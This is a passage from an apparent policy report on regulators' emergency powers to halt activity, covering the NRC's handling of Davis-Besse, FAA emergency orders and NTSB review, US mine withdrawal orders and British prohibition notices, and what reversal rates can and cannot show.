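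The court also reasoned that the commission could hardly hold hearings on better safety standards if critical testimony there could force existing plants to close. Low thresholds for stopping an activity can discourage a regulator from asking whether its rules are good enough, just as they can discourage companies from writing incident reports.

Nader lost, but the court examined the commission's reasons. Ten years later, in *Heckler v. Chaney*, the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, and lower courts have applied this to the NRC. As a result, people living near a plant usually cannot get a court to review the NRC's decision not to issue a pause order, though a company that receives one can.

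### The order the NRC did not issue at Davis-Besse

In November 2001, the NRC decided against issuing such an order. Earlier that year, workers at the Oconee power station in South Carolina had found cracks in some of a reactor's nozzles, the metal tubes that carry the control rods through the lid of the reactor vessel. Some of the cracks ran around the tube. If one went all the way round, the pressure inside the vessel could eject the nozzle and cooling water would pour out of the hole, which is the kind of accident emergency cooling systems are designed for.

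In August 2001 the NRC asked the operators of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or justify waiting. Davis-Besse was one of these, and other reactors of the same design had already turned out to have cracked or leaking nozzles. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until it shut the plant for refuelling at the end of March 2002. The NRC staff was not satisfied with FirstEnergy's reasons and drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of December.

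The staff never issued the order. FirstEnergy offered to stop on February 16, about six weeks before its planned refuelling, and the staff accepted.

In early March, workers repairing the nozzles found a hole in the lid about the size of a football. Boric acid in cooling water leaking from a cracked nozzle had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick held back the pressure at that spot, and it had begun to bulge.

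The draft order would have stopped the plant 47 days earlier, so the reactor would not have run for that time with only the lining in place. The order would not have prevented the hole, which had probably been growing for years. The staff were worried about cracks and did not know about the hole, so the order would have been right partly by luck, although an inspection is the usual way to find a problem nobody has thought of.

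The NRC's Inspector General reported in December 2002 that the agency seemed to have informally required absolute proof that a plant was unsafe before it would order a shutdown. It should have asked whether it still had reasonable assurance that the plant was safe. By this account, the staff was demanding the kind of certainty about danger that the commission had refused to require about safety in *Nader*. The Inspector General also found that a wish to reduce FirstEnergy's losses had largely driven the decision.

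The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the case in 2004. It found that the NRC had no specific guidance for deciding whether to shut a plant. The staff had used guidance written mainly for approving licence changes, and had relied on a flawed risk estimate. The office recommended that the NRC develop criteria and a clear process for such decisions.

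The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, denied that the agency had put money ahead of safety. In its defence, the staff had weighed a few more weeks of operation against the small chance that a nozzle would fail in that time, and none did. FirstEnergy had also misled the NRC by describing its earlier inspections of the lid as more thorough than they were. The company later agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution, and Geisen's ban arose from the same events. The NRC responded to the recommendation for criteria by saying that its existing rules and guidance were sufficient.

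FirstEnergy's false statements are the strongest part of this defence. A regulator cannot inspect every bolt, so it has to rely on what licensees tell it. But in November the staff already doubted that the inspections were good enough, which is why they drafted the order. The FDA would put a proposed trial on hold if the sponsor had not done the necessary tests, but the NRC was dealing with a plant that already had a licence, and it accepted the uncertainty from the missing inspection for a few more weeks.

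The NRC's own rules did not require stronger evidence before it ordered Davis-Besse to shut down. Cracks in similar reactors, together with the lack of a reliable inspection at Davis-Besse, would probably have met the adequate-evidence standard, which requires only reasonably trustworthy information. An order would also have cost less than an ordinary shutdown, because the plant had to stop within three months anyway and the order would mainly have brought the inspection forward. Officials seem to have applied a higher threshold than the one in the regulation, as at the DEA after the Cardinal Health case.

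## How fast review works in aviation, mining and British workplaces

Joseph Shea spent 144 days under the NRC's ban before a ruling in his favour took effect. A pilot whose licence the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) revokes in an emergency can get a ruling within about a week and, if they win, fly again at once. But the judge must assume for that ruling that all the FAA's allegations are true.

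Mine inspectors in the United States and safety inspectors in Britain can also stop work on the spot. Reviewers of their orders may examine whether the allegations are true, but no law requires them to decide within a fixed number of days.

### Emergency orders in aviation

The FAA certifies pilots, mechanics, repair stations and airlines. It can stop one person or company by suspending or revoking a certificate, whereas grounding the 737 MAX stopped a whole model of aircraft. Under the U.S. Code, the FAA must first tell the certificate holder the charges and, "except in an emergency", hear the holder's answer. The holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency. An appeal normally suspends the order until the NTSB decides, but an emergency order stays in effect during the appeal.

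A pilot has few grounds to dispute the FAA's finding of an emergency. The head of the FAA, called the Administrator, need only be "of the opinion" that an emergency related to air safety exists and requires immediate action. The statute does not specify how strong the evidence must be or how severe the harm.

*Aviation Safety*, a 1998 report by what is now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), counted 3,742 emergency cases among the 137,506 enforcement cases that the FAA closed in fiscal years 1990 to 1997, or about 3%. Many of the other cases were minor. Among actions against certificates, the emergency share rose from 10% in 1990 to an average of nearly 20% over the next seven years. The share rose partly because the FAA had begun to handle less serious cases without acting against the certificate, which reduced the total. But the number of emergency revocations also grew, from 184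 in fiscal 1990 to between 264 and 382 a year afterwards.

GAO traced this growth to a 1990 FAA decision to generally revoke a certificate immediately, instead of waiting for the appeal, if a case showed that the holder was not qualified. In aviation law, "qualified" covers honesty as well as skill. A mechanic who falsified a record could therefore receive an emergency order even if nothing suggested that an accident was imminent.

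GAO's *Aviation Safety* testimony noted that the FAA often took several months or longer to investigate and issue an emergency order, and that the certificate holder could keep flying or repairing aircraft in the meantime. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing on GAO's findings, the opening remarks mentioned complaints that the procedure presumed guilt and that the FAA used it to press people into surrendering their certificates.

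#### The petition

In April 2000, Congress gave certificate holders a way to challenge the FAA's finding that an emergency exists. Pilots called the measure the Hoover bill, after Bob Hoover, an aerobatic pilot who lost his medical certificate in 1993.

The holder has two days from receiving the order to petition the NTSB, which cannot extend this limit under the rules in the eCFR. The petition can be a letter and need not give reasons, but if it does, the FAA has two days to rebut them. One of the NTSB's administrative law judges must rule within five days of receiving the petition, without a hearing. If the judge grants it, the order is suspended until the appeal is over. The FAA cannot appeal that ruling, whereas an NRC licensee who wins at the same stage must wait for the commissioners to decide.

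The judge has to decide whether suspending the order during the appeal would probably compromise aviation safety, "assuming the truth" of the FAA's factual allegations. This assumption explains why petitions rarely succeed. Suppose the FAA accuses a mechanic of signing for inspections he never did, and he has dated photographs of himself doing them. The judge must still assume that he didn't do them, and it would obviously be unsafe to let a mechanic who invents inspections work for another two months.

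A petition can succeed only on an argument that would hold even if the holder were guilty. NTSB's *Rules of Practice in Air Safety Proceedings* (2012), a proposal published that February, describes a petition that succeeded. The FAA had accused a pilot of refusing a random drug test by leaving the testing centre before the process was complete. He showed that he had passed a breath test. He also showed that, about three hours after giving an insufficient sample, he had paid for a drug test at the same centre and passed it. These results suggested that he was not flying on drugs, though they did not prove that he had stayed when he should have. The judge granted the petition.

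His success is more surprising because the NTSB had earlier named refusing a drug test as conduct that ordinarily justifies immediate action. The FAA objected that the example made a petition look like a trial on the merits.

#### How the assumption came about

The NTSB first wrote rules for these petitions in July 2000. It copied the test federal courts used, so its judges would ask only whether the Administrator had abused his or her discretion. AVweb's *The "Hoover Dam"* reported that 24 airmen challenged emergency revocations in the first six months and none obtained a stay.

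The NTSB dropped that test in 2003, explaining in the Federal Register (2003) that it was too deferential for an agency with its own expertise in aviation safety. After that, a judge who disagreed with the FAA about the risk could set aside its emergency finding, even if the FAA's view was rational. The first 24 petitions are therefore weak evidence of how petitions are decided today.

But the NTSB kept the assumption that the allegations were true. It called an emergency determination "essentially a judgment call" and said that neither side had a burden of proof in the traditional sense. It expected the FAA to explain why the case was urgent, because otherwise the judge would decide without hearing the FAA's side. In the report's terms, the FAA has something like the burden of going forward, but at this stage it only has to give reasons for the urgency and does not have to produce evidence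 for its charges.

Pilots' and operators' groups objected to the assumption when the NTSB reopened its rules in 2010. The Air Line Pilots Association said an emergency order could take away a pilot's livelihood, and asked that the FAA show its evidence at once. The Aeronautical Repair Station Association said the assumption "effectively swallows the rule". The National Air Transportation Association proposed as a compromise that the judge presume the allegations true but let the holder rebut them. The Transport Workers Union wanted the FAA to show that it would probably win the case, as someone seeking an injunction must.

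The rule's supporters included a law firm, Carstens and Cahoon, which argued that Congress had never intended a separate hearing on the evidence, and that a mistaken order would last only 60 days anyway. An FAA inspector also supported the rule, writing that his colleagues already faced a heavy burden in gathering enough evidence for an emergency case.

The final version of the NTSB's *Rules of Practice in Air Safety Proceedings*, published in October 2012, kept the assumption, mainly for lack of time. With four judges to hold hearings in every state, the NTSB could not find a room, gather the parties, hear witnesses and write a decision within five days. It did not want to hold the hearings by telephone, because a judge cannot easily tell that way whether a witness is lying.

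This is a good argument against hearing witnesses, but not against reading documents. The same rule now requires judges to accept affidavits and other records, where appropriate, about whether there is an emergency. Letting them also read the mechanic's photographs would add perhaps an hour's work. A presumption that the holder could rebut with documents would help only people with clear written proof, and most disputes about who said what would still have to wait. But it would at least catch some cases in which the FAA had the wrong person or aircraft.

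The NTSB also said that its review already resembled a court's decision on an injunction. In February it had said nearly the opposite, that emergency determinations raise different questions. The February statement is more convincing, because a court deciding on an injunction considers whether the party seeking it is likely to win, and a judge who assumes the FAA's allegations are true has already decided most of that question.

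The Pilot's Bill of Rights, which became law in August 2012 while the NTSB was deliberating, ended the NTSB's duty to defer to the FAA's interpretation of its own regulations. It also requires the FAA to give certificate holders the releasable parts of its investigation report. This lets them see much of the case against them, though they still cannot dispute the facts in a petition.

#### Old facts and new emergencies

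Several groups also wanted judges to consider how long the FAA had known about a problem before declaring an emergency. The NTSB had said in 2003 that delay might occasionally be relevant but did not invalidate an otherwise proper judgment about safety. This is right up to a point, since delay does not make an unsafe pilot safer, and investigators may not know how serious a case is until they have finished. But if the FAA let someone fly for six months while it investigated, it should be able to explain why letting them fly for the two months of an appeal is too dangerous.

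The FAA may have another reason to declare an emergency. The NTSB's stale complaint rule lets a judge dismiss charges over events more than six months old unless the FAA had a good reason for the delay or the public interest requires a penalty. The rule does not protect a certificate holder whom the FAA accuses of being unqualified. *The FAA is declaring emergencies to get priority handling from the NTSB*, published by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) in December 2024, accuses the FAA of letting investigations drag on and then alleging a lack of qualification to escape the rule. It adds that the FAA can serve the order over the holidays, when lawyers are hard to find, and the two-day limit makes that a real handicap. The incentive exists, but the author represents pilots' interests and calls the view cynical, and proving it would require comparing dates across many cases.

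#### The appeal itself

The best argument for the petition process is that a real hearing soon follows. A holder has ten days to appeal against the order, and a petition counts as an appeal. The FAA must file its complaint within three days of receiving the appeal or of the ruling on the petition, whichever is later. The holder then has five days to answer, and any allegation the holder does not deny may be treated as admitted. The hearing must begin within 30 days of the appeal.

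At the hearing, the allegations are no longer assumed to be true. The FAA must prove them by a preponderance of the evidence, so the mechanic can now present his photographs. NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals* says that a typical hearing lasts one or two days. The judge announces the decision at the end. Either side then has two days to appeal to the NTSB's five-member Board, which must decide the case within 60 days of the original appeal.

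If a pilot lost the petition but won the hearing, and the FAA appeals to the Board, the judge's decision does not take effect until the Board rules. The pilot stays grounded until then, as Shea did, but a deadline limits the wait.

Holders may give up the fast timetable if they want longer to prepare. The order usually stays in force during the extra time, so someone with a complicated defence has to choose between an early hearing and a well-prepared one.

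The NTSB has sometimes found that an emergency revocation had no adequate basis. The FAA used an emergency order to revoke the certificate of Air Trek, an air carrier, and in 2009 the NTSB found the FAA's case unsupported. The NTSB later made the FAA pay Air Trek's legal fees, which the law allows only if the government's position was not "substantially justified".

GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1991) reports that the FAA issued 52 emergency revocations against air taxi and commuter operators between January 1987 and May 1991. Five of them, just under 10%, later ended in a reversal or a lighter penalty. Those five would be a larger share of the challenged orders unless every operator appealed. According to GAO, two-thirds of the carriers had eight aircraft or fewer, and none was a major airline. Even a 60-day limit may be too long for a company of that size, because its customers and pilots can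 go elsewhere while it waits.

Quick review also depends on having judges available. The NTSB had four in 2012, and NTSB's *Office of Administrative Law Judges* lists three judges and one vacancy. NTSB's *FY2027 Budget Submission* puts the whole office's cost at about $3.1 million in 2026 and proposes $3.6 million and two more posts for 2027. That money also covers ordinary appeals, so a reviewer who can rule within a week costs little by the standards of a federal agency.

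### Withdrawal orders in mines

FAA lawyers issue emergency orders after an investigation, but an inspector from the Mine Safety and Health Administration, part of the Department of Labor, may have to decide on the spot, while exposed to the danger. Section 107(a) of the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 (the Mine Act) requires an inspector who finds an imminent danger to determine how far it extends and order everyone out of that area. People needed to remove the danger may stay. The inspector can issue the order without finding a violation or getting a superior's approval.

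The Mine Act and the surface-mining law in *Hodel* both define imminent danger as a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause serious physical harm before anyone can correct it. The Mine Act protects miners, and the surface-mining law protects the public and the environment.

An earlier coal-mining law defined imminent danger in a similar way, and in the 1970s the appeals board that applied it added a probability test. In a case about the Freeman Coal Mining Company, the board asked whether an accident was at least as likely as not if normal mining continued. A federal appeals court upheld the order against Freeman in 1974. But the Senate committee that prepared the 1977 law rejected any definition of imminent danger based on a percentage, and in 1980 the commission that now reviews these orders declined to endorse the board's test.

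#### Review of the inspector's judgment

A mine operator has 30 days to ask the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, which is independent of the Department of Labor, to vacate the order. The Mine Act requires the commission to offer a hearing "forthwith" but sets no deadline. It also bars the commission and the courts from suspending the order in the meantime, so the operator, unlike the pilot, cannot petition for a suspension.

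The wait for a hearing matters less because the operator can usually end the order sooner by removing the danger. An inspector lifts the order after finding that the danger is gone. Better ventilation may clear methane within hours, while an unstable roof may take much longer to support. Miners have often been back at work for months by the time a judge hears the case.

Operators still have reasons to contest an order. The Mine Safety and Health Administration considers imminent-danger orders when it decides whether a mine has a pattern of violations, a finding that can expose the mine to much stricter enforcement. The order may also have come with a citation and a fine. Even if the operator wins, it must pay the miners it sent home for the rest of their shift and for up to four hours of the next one.

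The commission reviews the inspector's decision instead of simply making its own. This principle comes from a 1975 case, in which a federal appeals court upheld a withdrawal order against the Old Ben Coal Corporation. The court reasoned that an inspector has to act immediately to protect lives, and that reviewers should uphold the inspector's findings unless there is evidence that the inspector abused their discretion. The commission adopted this approach in 1989.

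In a 1993 case about the Island Creek Coal Company, the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission held that a judge does not have to accept an inspector's sincere belief that there was an imminent danger. The judge must ask whether the belief was reasonable in the circumstances, and the government must prove by a preponderance of the evidence that it was. This gives the mine operator more than a pilot gets from a petition, because the operator can dispute what the inspector saw.

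A judge reviewing a mine inspector's order asks what a sensible inspector would have concluded at the time. If the inspector saw loose rock falling from a crack in the roof and the crack visibly widened during the visit, the judge should uphold the order even if an engineer later concludes that the roof would have held for years. But if the crack looked old and the inspector refused to look at the foreman's measurements showing that it had not moved since January, the judge could vacate the order because the inspector ignored readily available evidence.

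### Prohibition notices in Britain

In Britain, an inspector who believes that an activity involves, or will involve, a risk of serious personal injury may serve a *prohibition notice* under section 22 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Most of these inspectors work for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace regulator, or for local councils. The notice must identify the cause of the risk, and it forbids the activity until someone fixes the problem. The inspector can make the notice take effect immediately, and breaching it is a crime that can lead to prison.

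The British test for stopping work does not specify how soon or how likely the injury must be. Parliament once allowed an immediate notice only if the risk was imminent, but removed that condition in 1987. A tribunal would presumably still not count a fanciful risk. An American workplace inspector needs a judge's order to stop work even when the danger is much more urgent.

The recipient of a prohibition notice has 21 days to appeal to an employment tribunal, an independent body that mostly hears disputes between workers and employers. The inspector has to establish that there was a risk, and the tribunal can cancel the notice or affirm it, with or without changes. The notice stays in force during the appeal unless the tribunal agrees to suspend it at the recipient's request. By contrast, an appeal automatically suspends an *improvement notice*, which orders a company to correct a breach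 of the law by a certain date but lets work continue.

#### Chevron's stairs

The law was unclear on whether the tribunal should assess the inspector's decision or the risk itself. The question reached the UK Supreme Court in *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea* (2018).

HSE inspectors visited one of Chevron's North Sea installations in April 2013. They found corrosion on the stairways and metal walkways leading to the helicopter deck, thought someone might fall through, and served a prohibition notice. Chevron appealed and had the metalwork tested. It passed the British strength standard, and the results indicated that nobody had been at risk of falling through. The tribunal took the results into account and cancelled the notice.

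The inspector argued that the tribunal should have ignored the test results, because nobody had them in April. The Court of Appeal in England had supported this view three years before the ruling, in a case about Rotary Yorkshire, an electrical contractor. It held that a tribunal should consider the facts the inspector knew or ought to have known when serving the notice. Scotland's highest civil court disagreed when it heard Chevron's case.

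The inspector's argument had merit. The Act allows a notice if the inspector is "of the opinion" that there is a risk, and an opinion can be reasonable even if it turns out to be wrong. Inspectors have to decide whether people may use a staircase before it can be tested in a laboratory. If tribunals use hindsight to overturn sensible decisions, inspectors may hesitate next time, and somebody could get hurt.

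The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Chevron. Lady Black, who gave the judgment, said that the appeal is against the notice, and the tribunal has to decide whether the risk existed when the inspector served it. The tribunal may use any relevant evidence, including evidence that came to light afterwards. The inspector's reasons are part of that evidence but do not limit what else the tribunal may consider. Lady Black did not accept that this would make notices less effective, because a notice binds from the start and an appeal does not normally suspend it. Cancelling it later need not imply criticism of the inspector.

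Evidence obtained after the notice can be used only if it concerns the facts as they stood when the notice was issued. The tests qualified because they showed how strong the metal had been in April. If Chevron had instead replaced the stairs in May, the strength of the new stairs would have been a reason to lift the notice, not to cancel it.

#### A reasonable inspector or a real danger

The mining and British approaches differ most clearly when an inspector was careful but wrong. Suppose an inspector's gas detector reads 6% methane, which is explosive, so the inspector orders the area cleared. The next day a laboratory finds that the detector was faulty and the true level was 0.5%. A judge applying the Mine Act would uphold the order if the inspector had no reason to distrust the detector, but a tribunal following *Chevron* would cancel a prohibition notice based on the same reading.

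Suppose the inspector had a working detector but never switched it on, and issued the order on a hunch. Later tests show that the methane had been at 6%. The American judge could find that the inspector acted unreasonably. The British tribunal should affirm the notice, because it can use later evidence to confirm a danger as well as to rule one out.

The British approach is fairer to the company. A notice on its record may affect its reputation and its chances of winning contracts, and an inspector's reasonable mistake should not leave it with a false record that its stairs were dangerous. The American approach gives inspectors a clearer standard, because they can tell at the time whether their investigation was careful, but not what a laboratory will later find.

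The effect on inspectors depends largely on how their managers treat a cancelled notice. If the HSE counts every cancellation as a failure, its inspectors could become as cautious as the DEA's lawyers did after the Cardinal Health case, even though the UK Supreme Court said that a cancellation need not lead to criticism of the inspector. The test used on review also affects how often decisions are reversed. A British cancellation may show only that better evidence became available after the notice was issued, whereas a mine order vacated on review ordinarily means that the inspector's judgment was unreasonable.

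A legislature could let a tribunal cancel an order because there was no danger, while recording that the inspector had good reason to issue it. That would clear the company without discouraging the inspector, and it would give anyone studying the orders both findings.

### The timetables compared

The table counts days from the order, assuming that the recipient receives it on the same day and uses all the time available.

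| Step | FAA emergency order | US mine withdrawal order | British prohibition notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order binds | Day 0 | Day 0 | Day 0, if the notice says so |
| Last day to challenge immediate effect | Day 2 | No such challenge | No separate deadline; requires an appeal |
| Ruling on immediate effect | By day 7 | None | No deadline |
| Last day to appeal against the order | Day 10 | Day 30 | Day 21 |
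| Hearing | By day 40 | "Forthwith", with no fixed day | No deadline |
| Final decision by the reviewing body | By day 70 | No deadline | No deadline |

A pilot who petitions on day 2 has also appealed on day 2, so the last two deadlines fall on days 32 and 62. Any of these cases can then go to the ordinary courts, where they may take years. Chevron's case ended almost five years after the inspectors' visit.

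The lack of a deadline for review matters least when the recipient can correct the problem. A mine operator can clear methane, and a company can usually strengthen a staircase for less than the cost of a lawsuit. A pilot accused of lying about an inspection has nothing to repair, so only a reviewer can end the order, and a deadline matters much more. The same is true of a company that is told its product is dangerous but believes it is not. That company could wait a long time for a British tribunal, and under the Mine Act no judge could suspend the order while it waited.

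## What counts of orders and reversals can show

Fast review limits the damage from a mistaken order, but it does not show how often regulators make mistakes. The usual measure is the *reversal rate*, the share of orders that a court, tribunal or other reviewer sets aside. It can be a share of all orders or only of those that recipients challenged, and anyone quoting it should say which. Orders that the regulator lifts because the recipient has fixed the problem do not count as reversals.

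Inspectors in Britain served 12,009 notices in 1977, according to a minister's answer recorded in the UK Parliament's *Prohibition and Improvement Notices*. Of these, 3,095 were prohibition notices and the rest were improvement notices. Seventy-seven appeals ended that year. Appellants withdrew 51, and tribunals dismissed 10, allowed 8, and upheld the notice with changes in the other 8.

Appellants therefore won 10% of all appeals, or 31% of the 26 that a tribunal decided. The share of decided appeals rises to 62% if a changed notice counts as a win. The eight successes equal less than 0.1% of the number of notices. The minister warned against comparing appeals with notices, because an appeal that ends in one year may concern a notice from the year before, and one appeal can cover several notices.

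### What counts as a reversal

Some British cases are hard to classify as wins or losses. In the Employment Tribunals' *Mr A A Wilson v Mr D Coackley* (2021), the tribunal affirmed a prohibition notice but deleted its reference to one section of the Health and Safety at Work Act. Mr Wilson had waited eight months for the decision, and it would be odd to count it as a win for him. But a tribunal that narrowed a notice from a whole factory to one machine would also have "modified" it, and the owner would benefit much more.

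The Employment Tribunals' judgment in *Mr L Griffiths and Others v Northampton Borough Council* (2020) decided three appeals together. The council agreed to the cancellation of two men's prohibition notices, and the judge dismissed a company's appeal. Two of the three appeals therefore succeeded, but the judge had to decide only the one that failed.

According to Local Government Lawyer, an inspector who changes their mind about a prohibition notice cannot withdraw it, because only a tribunal can cancel it. In the Employment Tribunals case *SEC UK Limited v Timothy Underwood (Health and Safety Executive)* (2022), a judge cancelled two notices without a hearing in March 2022 because nobody contested the appeal. A cancelled notice can therefore look like a defeat for a British regulator when the regulator had only changed its mind.

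In US aviation, a case that the regulator withdraws before a hearing may not count as a defeat. The FAA withdrew its case against two people before their hearing, and the NTSB decided that they were not "prevailing parties" who could recover their legal fees. A comparison of the two countries' reversal rates would partly measure this difference in how withdrawn cases are counted.

### The available figures

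The table gives the most useful figures for each power. A dash means that there seems to be no readily available figure.

| Power | Orders a year | Share challenged | Challenges that succeed | Usual duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA clinical hold | 380 at the drug centre (fiscal 2022) | — | — | Median probably close to a year for first-time applications (fiscal 2013) |
| FDA food detention | — | — | — | Up to 20 days, sometimes 30 |
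| NRC immediately effective order | — | — | — | — |
| DEA immediate suspension order | 6 (fiscal 2017) | — | — | Average of 459 days to a final decision (2012) |
| EPA emergency pesticide suspension | Far fewer than 1 | — | Too few for a rate | — |
| FAA emergency order | About 470 (fiscal 1990–1997) | Roughly 10% (2000) | 0 of 24 petitions (2000) | At most 60 days from appeal to final ruling |
| US mine withdrawal order | — | — | — | Until the operator removes the danger; no average |
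| British prohibition notice | 3,095 (1977) | — | — | Until the recipient fixes the problem; no average |

The table omits the British appeal figures because they combine prohibition notices with improvement notices. The 10% for aviation is a rough estimate, calculated by dividing the 24 petitions filed in about six months of 2000 by the roughly 235 emergency orders the FAA would have issued in that time at its 1990s rate. It covers only petitions against the finding of an emergency, though pilots can also appeal against the order itself.

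The two middle columns are almost empty, so outsiders cannot calculate even a rough reversal rate for most of these powers. A legislator who hears that courts "hardly ever" overturn a regulator's pause orders should ask how many orders the regulator issued and how many of them reached a court.

### Why a low rate proves little

Suppose a regulator issues 1,000 orders. Recipients challenge 50, and reviewers set aside 5 of those. The reversal rate is 10% of challenged orders but 0.5% of all orders, and the regulator will prefer to quote the lower figure.

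Neither figure accounts for errors among the 950 orders that nobody challenged. If a fifth of those were also wrong, there would be 190 more mistakes, for a total of 195 and a true error rate of 19.5%. Even if the reviewers were right about all 50 challenges, the reversals show only that the true rate is between 0.5%, if every unchallenged order was sound, and 95.5%, if all of them were wrong.

A recipient may have good reasons not to appeal a bad order. A mine operator can often fix the alleged danger and resume work long before a hearing. A drug company may not want to fight the FDA when it will need the agency's approval later. In Britain, companies have often thought it better to comply with a notice than to appeal, according to Local Government Lawyer. The tribunal there can also order one side to pay the other's costs. Chevron was unusual because it appealed even though it had already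 replaced its stairs, according to Moorepay's *Supreme Court Ruling Opens up Scope for H&S Appeals*. By then the appeal was about its record, not access to the helicopter deck.

The reviewers' decisions on the challenged orders also do not always prove that those orders were sound. AVweb reports that of the 24 aviation petitions in 2000, the judge rejected six on procedural grounds, such as missing the deadline or leaving out a copy of the order. He denied the other 18 under a test that required him to assume the FAA's allegations were true.

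One of the 18 came from an aircraft dispatcher named Baird. In March 2000 an FAA audit of her training school found gaps in its records. She promptly sent the FAA certified details of her training, heard nothing for five months, and then received an emergency suspension. The judge called the FAA's silence "quite dismaying" but upheld the order, because he had to accept the allegation that she could not be shown to be qualified. He told the article's author that it would be hard to think of anything that could justify suspending an emergency order.

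Under a test like that, we can learn almost nothing about the orders from a record of no reversals in 24 cases. By contrast, pilots and others who appealed to the full NTSB after a hearing won 15 of 61 appeals in 2002, or about 25%, according to AVweb's *Reviewing NTSB Appeals in 2002*. Those appeals included ordinary cases and challenged judges' decisions, so the two rates are not directly comparable. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the test mattered.

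When the NTSB asked in 2010 whether it should change its test for petitions, one commenter defended the existing test partly by arguing that the NTSB had found the FAA's emergency decisions valid in the vast majority of cases. This argument is circular because the test had helped produce those results.

An agency can also win in court on procedural grounds. The law review note *Non-Reviewability of Emergency Suspension Powers* describes a case from before EPA took over pesticide regulation, in which the Secretary of Agriculture suspended a pesticide as an imminent hazard and its manufacturer sued. A federal appeals court held that it could not review the suspension because the manufacturer had not yet used the remedies available within the department. A count of court cases would include this as a win for the Secretary, although the court had not decided whether the pesticide was dangerous.

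Finally, a regulator can keep its reversal rate low by acting only when it is certain to win. Dangerous activities would then continue whenever the evidence was good but not conclusive. The DEA's lawyers seem to have moved toward this approach after the Cardinal Health case.

### Needless orders and unjustified ones

In the invented example, a "wrong" order could mean two things. An order is *needless* if there turns out to have been no danger, and *unjustified* if the evidence at the time did not meet the threshold for issuing it. The FDA's hold on lacutamab was justified but needless, because the drug had not caused the patient's death.

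The difference is greatest when the threshold is low. With a threshold of 5%, a regulator that estimates risks accurately could issue 20 orders that are all justified, even though 19 turn out to be needless. A British tribunal applying *Chevron* would cancel those 19 if their recipients appealed and could prove there had been no danger. A reviewer who considered only the evidence available when the orders were issued would uphold all 20. The regulator's reversal rate could therefore be 95% or zero, depending on the test used to review its orders.

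A change in the test tribunals apply can also produce a misleading trend. If cancellations rose after *Chevron* let tribunals use later evidence, the rise would not mean inspectors had become careless.

### Few orders

A regulator that issues one order in ten years may be overseeing a safe industry. In that case, accidents and near misses should also be rare, and the regulator's inspectors should seldom ask for an order.

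If inspectors keep requesting orders and managers keep refusing them, the threshold for issuing one may be too high. A count of refusals would have understated this problem at the DEA, because field offices had become reluctant to send in cases.

Alternatively, companies may be stopping before the regulator has to order them to. *Suspension and Negotiation of Rate Proposals by Federal Regulatory Agencies* (1972) describes this happening at agencies that could suspend a company's proposed price change. Faced with a suspension, a company might withdraw the proposal or ask what changes would satisfy the agency. The threat of suspension alone could have the same effect, and courts ordinarily could not review that threat.

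A threat that works is cheaper and quicker than an order. But it leaves no written finding to examine or appeal against, so mistakes are harder to detect. Outsiders could tell whether a company gave in to a strong case or a weak one only from a record of voluntary halts that included the regulator's reasons for raising the matter.

### Pauses that never happened

Regulators document the orders they issue, but often leave no record when they decide not to issue one. If a regulator leaves 20 risky plants running and one has an accident, there may be an inquiry, but nobody is likely to ask whether the regulator should have stopped the other 19.

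Inquiries still provide much of the best evidence about missed pauses. The NRC's decision on Davis-Besse and the FAA's three-day wait over the 737 MAX are well known because investigators could compel or persuade officials to hand over drafts and estimates. But investigators know the outcome, which makes it much easier to pick out the warning that mattered from the hundreds that came to nothing. Inquiries also depend on what officials wrote down. If the NRC staff had only discussed an order for Davis-Besse in a meeting, instead of drafting one, it would have been much harder to show how close they came to issuing it.

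### Research on summary action

Lawyers call an agency's decision to act before a hearing *summary action*. James Freedman's *Summary Action by Administrative Agencies* (University of Chicago Law Review, 1972) is a well-known early treatment. A separate opinion in the US Supreme Court's *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Oregon Pacific Industries, Inc.* soon cited it to support the point that summary action may impose hardships that fuller consideration would show were unnecessary.

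That case illustrates a mistake that reversal rates usually miss: keeping an emergency order in force after its justification has ended. In May 1973 the commission, which regulated railways, issued an emergency order about a shortage of freight cars. The order was due to expire on July 31, but the commission kept it in force. Its lawyer later conceded that the emergency had passed and that the order survived largely because of the lawsuit over it. According to the opinion, the commission had the power to act, but the justification for acting summarily "ends with the emergency".

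This literature contains more argument than measurement. No study seems to have gone back to a random sample of pause orders and worked out how many were mistaken. GAO's 1991 count of emergency revocations against small air operators comes closer than most, but it covered only one industry and relied on the outcome of each case. FDA researchers classified the reasons for 125 clinical holds but did not assess whether the holds were right.

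Such a study would be difficult because a successful pause often leaves no evidence of what would have happened without it. If a company abandons a drug after a hold, nobody learns whether the drug would have injured the next ten patients. A researcher could more easily judge whether an order was justified, because that requires only the regulator's file.

### What a new regulator should publish

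A legislature creating a pause power should require the regulator to publish the following from its first order:

- the number of companies or activities it could have stopped, so that readers can calculate a rate;
- for each order, the date, the ground, what it stopped, the kind of evidence, and the regulator's estimate of how likely the harm was;
- when and why each order ended, separating problems that the recipient fixed from cases in which the regulator changed its mind;
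- the dates and outcome of each challenge, with separate categories for procedural rejections, concessions, partial changes and rulings on the evidence;
- requests for an order that managers refused, and their reasons;
- voluntary halts that followed a warning from the regulator;
- the results of a yearly outside review of a random sample of unchallenged orders and refused requests.

Total orders can mislead without the number of cases in which the regulator could have issued one. Pink Sheet reports that the number of investigational new drug applications at the FDA office for cell and gene therapies rose from fewer than 400 in 2014 to 666 in 2020, so a constant number of clinical holds would have meant a falling rate.

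The outside review is the most expensive item and probably the most valuable. If reviewers in the invented example read 100 of the 950 unchallenged files, chosen at random, and found that 20 of the orders were unjustified, the true share among all 950 would probably be between 12% and 28%. If the rulings on the 50 challenged orders were correct, the overall error rate would be between about 12% and 27%. That range is still wide, but much narrower than the 0.5% to 95.5% range without the review.

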